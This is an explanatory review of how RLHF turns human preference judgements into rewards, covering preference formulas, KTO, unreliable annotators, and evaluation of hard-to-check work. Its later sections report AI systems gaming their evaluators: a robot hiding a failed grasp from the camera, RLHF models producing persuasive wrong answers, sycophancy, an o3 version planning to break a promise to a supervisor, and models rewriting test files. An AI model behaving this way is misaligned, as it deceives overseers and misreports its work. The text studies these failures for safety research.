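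Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. They also used simulated judges to test whether comparisons or numerical totals were better to learn from. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari, so the advantage of comparisons did not hold even across these toy tasks.

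The practical claim transferred to language models such as InstructGPT. Its roughly 33,000 rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, though pairs from the same ranking overlap. But one 2017 finding seems to have transferred less well. When the simulated judges gave all their comparisons at the start of training, agents exploited gaps in the reward model. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback generally has to continue throughout training. InstructGPT's annotators did most of their work beforehand, and the model still improved a great deal. It probably helped that the model could already write fluently and that a penalty kept it close to its starting point, whereas the Pong agent began with random play.

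### Total reward or good decisions

To turn choices into rewards, Christiano and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry formula to each clip's partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip. For clips $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$,

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sum_{\sigma_1} r \,-\, \sum_{\sigma_2} r)}}.$$

This assumes that people ignore everything that happens after the clip ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond instead to regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions:

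$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right].$$

$V^*$ and $Q^*$ are defined as in the advantage function, except that the agent follows the best possible policy instead of its current one. Each term is therefore an advantage with its sign reversed. The regret model puts the two clips' regrets into the same formula, so the clip with less regret is more likely to be chosen.

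Suppose a dog is five steps from home and loses 1 for every step it takes. One clip shows it taking two steps towards home, and the other shows it taking two steps away:

| Clip | Reward within the clip | Best possible return afterwards | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards home | −2 | −3 | −5 | 0 |
| Two steps away | −2 | −7 | −9 | 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the first formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret model predicts that 98% of them will choose the clip of the dog heading home.

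The two models also differ in how they account for luck. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but under the regret model the purchase is a mistake if the ticket was a bad bet.

Knox and colleagues tested the formulas on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants drove a delivery van across a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for an ordinary move, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these rules by driving the van, with the rewards expressed in dollars, and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

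Regret predicted the judgements better. The average penalty per choice, calculated as in reward-model training, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choice a participant made. Some participants answered "same", for which 50% is the best possible prediction, so both formulas did somewhat better on the remaining pairs. Still, neither predicted individual choices very well.

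The van's position at the end of a clip also affected which clip people preferred. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they tended to choose the clip that improved the van's prospects. The contractors who rewarded progress in Enduro may have judged clips in a similar way. But the van experiment used only one map. Its participants had also just learned exactly what everything was worth, whereas annotators rarely know that much about the effects of an answer.

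The choice of formula mattered less for training than for prediction. Both formulas always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 or more human comparisons, though the regret formula succeeded more often with about 90 or fewer. Knox and colleagues also collected extra pairs to help the partial-return formula, which had done worse than random driving without them.

Partial return also has a logical weakness. If a developer adds 2 to the reward for every step, the totals for two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so the formula predicts the same choices. But the dog now gains 1 per step instead of losing 1, and has a reason never to go home. Under this formula, a developer can't tell from people's choices which version is right. Christiano and colleagues had made every training episode run continuously or for a fixed time, which avoids the problem because the agent can't change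 its total by finishing early or late.

### A reward model that may contain advantages

If people choose by regret, a developer who uses the partial-return formula will misinterpret what the reward model has learned. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the model then approximates each action's advantage, which is its value relative to the best action available. For the dog, a step towards home has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2.

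This mistake can be harmless. If the values are exact, the best possible total is 0, and the dog gets it by never taking a wrong step. However heavily the dog discounts the future, it can take the action with the highest value at each step, much as a TAMER agent does. This may explain why the partial-return formula has trained many agents successfully despite describing people poorly.

Learned values are never exact, though. If the values in a loop of moves add up to slightly more than 0, an agent that sums them can gain by repeating the loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish, even in a task where it should keep going. In 1,080 runs with simulated preferences on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared agents that summed the learned values with agents that picked the move with the highest value. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the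 better agent was the one expected from this explanation.

They then apply the argument to ChatGPT, InstructGPT and other chatbots. Developers train these models to maximise the score of a single reply, ignoring the rest of the conversation. That would be a strange choice if the score measured only the reply's immediate benefit. It makes more sense if annotators have already considered how the reply will affect the rest of the conversation. For example, a clarifying question doesn't help the user immediately, but an annotator may prefer it to a confident guess because the next reply will be better.

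The training procedure is identical under either interpretation, so the success of chatbots can't show which is correct. The experiments in the 2023 paper used only simulated preferences, so they provide no evidence about annotators either. If two complete answers to the same prompt each end the task, regret and partial return make the same prediction, because nothing follows.

The distinction matters when people judge part of a conversation or of an AI agent's long task. A developer who treats the scores as ordinary rewards might add them up over many turns. Because comparisons don't determine where zero lies, every turn could get a positive score. The model could then increase its total by making the conversation longer, just as models rewarded with the sum of their step scores padded their solutions.

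### Teaching people to answer as the formula assumes

Developers could try to get people to choose as the formula predicts, instead of looking for a formula that fits how people already choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this with the delivery task.

In the first experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or regret while they chose, but weren't told to use it. Showing either number significantly shifted choices towards the corresponding formula, with 39 to 43 people per condition. This only tests whether people can be influenced, because both numbers are calculated from the true rewards, and a developer who already knew those wouldn't need anyone's judgement.

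The other two methods don't need the true rewards while people are judging. In one, the researchers taught participants to calculate partial return or regret before they judged any clips. In the other, they changed only the question:

| Method | People per condition | Moved choices towards partial return? | Moved choices towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
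| Training, same task | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | Yes | No |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not tested |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | 9 | Not tested | No significant effect |

The regret training did not carry over to a new task, in which a spaceship flies to Earth. This is especially relevant to RLHF because developers would have to train annotators on examples and then give them different work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret exhausted people, and participants reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, and untrained people in that experiment already followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return, which is further evidence for the regret model.

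Getting people to follow a formula doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. Participants trained on partial return for the original task followed it closely, but agents that learned from their choices did comparatively badly. The researchers attribute this to a logical weakness in the formula, which leaves the right rewards uncertain even when people's answers follow it perfectly.

These experiments had only nine or ten people per condition, and their significance tests compared individual choices instead of people, so they provide little evidence about how well such training would work on average. The direction of the larger effects is more credible, particularly because showing people the numbers worked in a bigger sample. For language models, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to matter mainly in tasks with many steps, since the preference models make largely the same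 predictions about single replies.

### Prospect theory as a training method

One training method takes its formula directly from laboratory psychology. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain why people don't simply choose the gamble with the highest average payoff. In their account, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as their current wealth. Losses weigh more than equal gains, and each additional dollar matters less. For a gain or loss of $z$ dollars, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed

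$$v(z) = \begin{cases} z^{0.88} & \text{for gains} \\ -2.25\,(-z)^{0.88} & \text{for losses,} \end{cases}$$

with the numbers taken from the median participant. Winning \$100 is then worth about 58 and losing \$100 about −129, which explains why many people would refuse to bet \$100 on a fair coin.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, turned this idea into a way of training language models, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer, which is cheaper to collect than a comparison. Let $r$ be the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become since training began. Let $z_0$ be a reference point, an estimate of how far the model's answers have drifted on average. Training maximises

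$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if it is undesirable.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable answers count, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the curve flattens.

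KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons, in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test, replacing direct preference optimisation with KTO raised a model's score on school-level mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. The model still scored 50.0% when trained with KTO on only one answer from each pair. Other researchers have since adapted KTO for image generators (*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, 2024) and to make reasoning models more factual (*MR-Align*, 2025).

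KTO doesn't establish that annotators judge text much as Kahneman and Tversky's participants judged gambles, because its default version leaves out loss aversion, the most famous part of prospect theory, and gives desirable and undesirable answers equal weight. After adjusting for the number of each, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable answers the same weight or up to 50% more. When they gave undesirable answers twice the weight, close to the 2.25 from the gambling experiments, the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. They suggest that producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones on most such tests, and that the opposite may hold for preventing toxic language.

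The other two features of the theory did help. Removing the reference point lowered scores by about four points on both the mathematics and the reasoning tests. Replacing the S-shaped curve with one that flattens only for gains lowered scores by 9 to 11 points. However, the reference point is a property of the model, not a measurement of people. There is also a simpler explanation for the curve's benefit. Because it flattens at both ends, KTO largely ignores answers whose label strongly conflicts with what the model has learned so far. Many of these labels are probably mistakes, so ignoring them would help no matter how people perceive gains and losses.

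Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that a formula for monetary gambles almost certainly doesn't describe how people judge text. KTO's results are evidence about which training method works better. A test of the psychology would have to measure how much people value answers of different quality and whether a bad answer bothers them more than a good one pleases them.

### Answers without opinions behind them

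All these formulas assume that the annotator has a preference to reveal. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often don't. It draws on ideas from psychology and survey research, including the *non-attitude*, an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions changed almost at random when interviewers asked them again later.

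A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. People respond differently to a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate than to the same treatment described as having a 10% mortality rate. They may also choose A over B and then give B the higher rating, so a model can learn different things from comparisons than from ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of both in PRISM, whose participants rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. Both datasets use a scale of about 100 points. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of PRISM cases and 36% of PluriHarms cases.

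In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and answer were identical each time. One person said "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because the content gave people nothing to have an opinion about. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. These proportions apply only to cases the researchers had already selected for inconsistency, and they depend on the researchers' reading of the content.

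Inconsistency also affected the overall verdicts in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

That figure doesn't show that the original verdicts were wrong, because removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because their ratings have little room to differ, so the filter may favour strict annotators over lenient ones who have real opinions. PluriHarms also measures consistency with only seven pairs of prompts, and other prompts might give a different result. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

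These results are also hard to apply to RLHF, which mostly uses comparisons, because a change in someone's overall strictness cancels out when they compare two answers. The closest PluriHarms comes to testing comparisons is four pairs of prompts in which one prompt was clearly more harmful than the other. Annotators got the order wrong by more than 15 points in 8% of cases. This suggests that people are more reliable about order than about scores, at least when the difference is clear. Annotators who have to choose between two bland or equally good answers could still be guessing.

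### What unstable choices can still teach

A preference doesn't have to be stable to be useful. If a person chooses A over B in 75% of situations, the Bradley-Terry formula represents this weak preference as a gap of about 1.1 between their scores. If the choices vary independently, combining them gives a more reliable result. A majority of three choices favours A 84% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 97%.

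Random answers mostly weaken the signal. Suppose annotators with an opinion choose A 80% of the time, but 30% of annotators have no opinion and guess. A then gets

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 71\%$$

of the votes. The gap between the scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90, but A still comes out ahead. Christiano and colleagues allowed for something like this in 2017 by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so their formula never predicted a choice with more than 95% confidence.

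The outcome changes if people without an opinion all lean the same way. If they always pick the longer answer, and that is B, A's share falls to 56%. If 40% of the annotators behave like this, B wins. Collecting more votes from similar annotators would only make the wrong result look more certain. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that weak preferences are worth learning from, but they object to treating them the same way as guesses and responses to superficial features.

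Developers could instead give each judgement a different weight. Many preference models include a rationality parameter, usually written $\beta$ (not the $\beta$ in KTO), which says how reliably people choose the better option:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, people choose A 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ but only 52% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$. Developers normally use one value for all judgements. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose setting it separately for each one. An AI judge estimates the probability $D$ that the chosen answer reflects a known cognitive bias, and then

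$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the probability at which $\beta$ falls to one half and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a $\beta$ of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02 and so has almost no influence.

Their main test used about 29,000 questions designed to reveal cognitive biases. One well-known question of this type describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The researchers created training data in which the biased answer was preferred three times out of four.

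A 7-billion-parameter model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before this training. After training with a fixed $\beta$, it got fewer than 2% right, because it had learned to give the answer that usually won. With a variable $\beta$, it got 67.6% right. The improvement depended on how well the AI judge recognised each type of bias. Compared with a fixed $\beta$, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for types the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types on which it was close to guessing.

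All the biased choices in these experiments were simulated, so the results show that the algorithm can recover from simulated errors, not that real annotators make such errors this often. The questions also had known correct answers. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI model decides which of people's stated preferences to discount. That risk is fairly small for the Linda problem, which has a logically correct answer. But when an annotator is deciding whether a neutral answer about Kanye West is balanced or evasive, a model that discounts either view as a bias may be substituting its own opinion.

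## Judging work that is hard to check

People's choices can guide training well only if people can tell which behaviour is better. In a toy task they usually can, because they can see whether the pins fall or the dog walks into the house. Experimenters rarely need to state this assumption, since they pick tasks that make it true. In frontier training the assumption is often false, because human judgement matters most for work that software can't check, such as advice or a long report, where a mistake may go unnoticed for months.

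When people can't see whether an agent succeeded, they rely on signs of success, such as a confident tone or a program that passes a few tests. Training on their feedback makes those signs more common, whether or not the agent succeeds more often.

### The hand in front of the camera

An early example comes from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work training agents from comparisons of short clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help evaluators judge depth.

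The robot didn't need to know about the camera or the viewer to do this. Some movement presumably happened to look like a grasp, an evaluator approved of it, and training made it more common. The remedy was also simple, because the researchers knew what a real grasp involved and only had to make it visible. An evaluator who doesn't know what a correct answer looks like has no obvious way to make one easier to recognize.

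### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar failure in language models. They chose two tasks with known answers that an evaluator can't check quickly. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a two-choice question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words) and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and the researchers used an average of 34 tests per problem to determine whether the program worked.

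The evaluators were fairly skilled. For the passages, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question. For the programs, they hired ten computer science or electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes each and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

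The reward for the passage task came from a reward model trained either on Chatbot Arena votes or on earlier human judgements of similar arguments. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

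| | Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Passages, reward from judgements of arguments | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more correct in any of the three cases. In the second, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

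If evaluators approve more wrong answers, their approval can become nearly useless as evidence that an answer is right. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and evaluators approve 70% of those. If they also approve 41% of the wrong ones, the chance that an approved answer is right is $0.35/(0.35+0.205)$, or 63%. If they approve 65% of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 52%.

After RLHF, the model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the programmers evaluating them had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while a program written before RLHF for the same problem passed 58.3% but had an error that was easy to find. The programmers spent slightly longer evaluating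 the programs written after RLHF, so lack of effort doesn't explain the results.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code, and their findings cast doubt on what caused the effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training software cut each passage to about a tenth of the average passage length. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. Neither the model nor its reward model usually had the information needed to identify the right answer, so training could improve little except how persuasive the arguments were.

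Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena case with a newer model that wrote out its reasoning, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it stayed close to chance when the same newer model was used with the shortened passages. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or test the other two cases. For programming, where the software had shortened only about a third of the problem descriptions, they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect.

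*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply in which Wen's team says many companies also have to shorten their training texts. The team had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

The human evaluations still support the claim that RLHF can make wrong outputs more convincing to people when the reward doesn't depend on the facts. They are poor evidence of how often this happens in well-run training, and the percentages probably shouldn't be applied to any other system. Frontier models can easily read a 4,000-word story, but the same conditions could return with questions that are too hard for both the model and its evaluators.

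### Preferring agreement to correction

Agreement with the user is another unreliable sign of quality. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them when it shouldn't. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH, Anthropic's collection of annotators' choices. A language model labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, and the researchers estimated how each feature affected the annotator's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was chosen. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful answers.

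Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and asked crowd workers to choose between a correction with an explanation and a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the mistake. The workers couldn't look anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. A reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar errors. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time, and it nearly always scored a sycophantic answer higher than a correction without an explanation. The sycophantic answers were unusually strong because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

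The crowd workers were judging answers to someone else's misconception, so wanting their own views confirmed can't be the whole explanation. Some may have shared the misconception, and others probably couldn't tell which answer was right.

Agreement isn't always a fault, since a user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claims were valid as well as how far each answer agreed with them. They compared HH and Chatbot Arena with Community Alignment, the five-country collection that Zhang and colleagues built from deliberately varied answers. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

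| User's claim | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

People's preference for agreement was weak overall, and much of it was for answers that agreed with valid claims. In Chatbot Arena, however, voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Those voters write their own prompts, so they may be judging answers about their own quarrels. The three collections also differ in their subjects, instructions and answers, so comparing them can't establish why Chatbot Arena is different.

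A weak preference can still have a large effect once training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the effect from the standard RLHF objective, in which $\beta$ sets the cost of drift. If answers that agree with a false claim score $\Delta$ higher than corrections, and nothing else affects the scores, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreeing by

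$$e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), and people choose the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that preference into a reward gap of 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds by 2.72, so the model now agrees 40% of the time. If people choose the agreeing answer 57% of the time, the gap is about 0.282 and the model ends up agreeing 81% of the time. If people slightly prefer the correction instead, training reduces agreement by the same arithmetic.

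Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement or correction when a user is wrong. They added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions, then used the reward models to score 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question. Agreement scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they generated several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score, the model agreed more often on those prompts and less often on the others. They propose subtracting a penalty whenever a model agrees with a false claim, but this requires a reliable way to recognise false claims, which the evaluators lacked.

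### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

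This was an early assessment. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and it didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The account explains more clearly why nobody stopped the release. Standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. In judging the update safe to release, OpenAI therefore relied partly on the same kind of judgement that had probably helped cause the problem.

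Experiments since then have found that users tend to like sycophantic models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than other answers, and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

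Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared GPT-5.4-mini's ordinary behaviour with its behaviour under three sets of instructions. One set put accuracy first, and the other two asked for mild or strong sycophancy. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was still right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Yet people who discussed policy questions or revised emails with the accuracy-first version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

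Those participants never saw the accuracy scores, and their own tasks seldom had a right answer they could check the sycophantic versions against. So although they could notice being contradicted, they had little chance to notice being misled. The sycophantic versions didn't get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one, but each of the two studies had about 50 people per version, which was probably too few to detect a difference smaller than half a standard deviation.

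### A learner that can model its evaluator

Everything described so far could happen even if the learner has no information about its evaluator. A capable language model may also infer what its evaluator rewards. TAMER's agent predicts its trainer's feedback too, but only as a number for each move. It doesn't represent what the trainer can see or why the trainer gave that feedback. A language model was trained on a lot of text about how people and programs grade work, and it can use this to predict what an evaluator will check before its first attempt.

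*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect this, because a model that serves its developers and one that serves its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Asking the model to choose between its developers and its grader doesn't work well either, since it may recognise the question as a test.

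The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts describing a grader that preferred, for example, double quotation marks in code and users who preferred single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used double quotation marks 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap of 40 percentage points would measure how much the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. A model that followed the users' preferences instead would have a negative gap.

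They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against European law. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed much less. This counts against the idea that later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, because that should have widened the gaps in those comparisons too.

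Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, while the documents for the other reversed these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
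|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but hardly changed when it believed only the leadership did. In one example of its written reasoning, it recalled that the leadership regards a broken promise as a serious failure, considered how the task would be graded, and then planned to make the promise and break it.

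The evidence comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was small or uncertain. The graders in the documents were automated, so the study can't show that models treat human annotators the same way. It establishes that a model can learn to put a grader's preferences above its developers'. Experiments with a grid-world agent could not have revealed this, because such an agent doesn't represent graders or developers.

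Good behavior in training is weaker evidence of later good behavior for a reward-seeking model than for a simple agent. If a virtual dog stays off the flowers throughout training, its trainer can expect it to do the same on that map tomorrow. A reward-seeking model that keeps its promises while evaluators are checking for honesty may still break them when it believes the grader wants something else.

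### What helps evaluators see

Automatic checks help most when they are complete. In a study by Wen and colleagues, programmers who could run code for ten minutes still misjudged 45.7% of the programs the model wrote after RLHF, while the full set of tests showed whether each program was correct. When the researchers used the true result as the reward, the model became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

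Access to the source matters a great deal for questions about a text. In Chandna and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was near chance without the source and 72% with it. But they gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, so the result doesn't show how much the evaluator's access contributed on its own.

More time should also help with such questions. Three to five people had established the correct answers that Wen's team used, without a time limit, so careful readers can evidently judge these questions. But an evaluator would need about 15 minutes to read each passage, instead of three minutes in total, and the team didn't test how well people resist a persuasive wrong argument when they have that long.

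Expert judgment is harder to quantify than user ratings. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with a GPT-4o update that user ratings hadn't shown, but they couldn't say exactly what it was, and the company released the update anyway. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it will treat such concerns as grounds for blocking a release.

AI systems can help evaluators by writing critiques, generating tests, dividing a task into smaller parts or debating each other. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers had seldom tried these aids on errors subtle enough to mislead people, so their benefit in the hardest cases was largely unknown. Success on easier cases may not predict success on harder ones. For example, a method that reads a model's internal activity had identified deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the faulty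 programs that Wen's model wrote after RLHF.

Automatic tests show whether a learner has succeeded only if it can't change them, and a capable learner can also learn to do that. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rewarded two models for passing tests on coding tasks, and both learned to rewrite the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model followed its grader's preference between two coding styles. The average gap had grown from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

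Personal advice can't be checked against a full set of tests or a source text. Someone who asks whether to forgive a brother may never learn whether the answer was good, but can still give it a thumbs up. Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage Willison quoted in May 2026.

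## Experiments in which people play the part of AI

When evaluators can't check an answer against a source text or a set of tests, hearing someone argue against it may still help them judge it more accurately. In 2019, language models couldn't yet argue sensibly enough to test this properly, so Irving and Askell (2019) proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people play the part of the AI instead.

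Some researchers worried that toy tasks hide people's weaknesses as judges, which might appear only in harder material, such as a discussion about values. Safety researchers mostly used video games, robots and grid worlds because AI could learn those tasks. An experiment that involves only people can use any question people are able to discuss, so researchers could study realistic questions years before AI could handle them.

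### Debate and its premises

They most wanted to test debate, a scheme that Irving and two colleagues had proposed in 2018. Two AI agents defend different answers to a question, and a person reads the exchange and picks the winner. Developers would train the agents only to win. If someone asks where to go on holiday, one agent might say Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska agent objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali agent replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person knew neither fact but can see that the objection fails. If the Alaska agent is a good debater and doesn't raise a stronger objection, there probably isn't one.

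The case for studying this with human debaters rests on four premises:

1. People's values are too complex to write down as rules, so developers have to ask people for judgements.
2. People often judge badly, but there are better answers that they would give with more knowledge and time.
3. A judge can follow arguments that he or she couldn't have produced, and refuting a lie is easier than defending one.
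4. What researchers learn from human debaters will also hold for machine debaters.

Irving and Askell call the last premise "a hard ask". They accept it mainly because the judge is a person in both cases, and people change much less than algorithms do. But human debaters may be poor liars or give themselves away. If a judge tells both debaters to list as many details as they can in 15 seconds, the honest one will usually do better, because inventing details takes longer. A machine might have no such trouble, so a human experiment could make honesty look like a stronger strategy than it is. Judges may also treat human and machine debaters differently. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that judges are likely to defer too much to an AI system that they believe knows more than they do.

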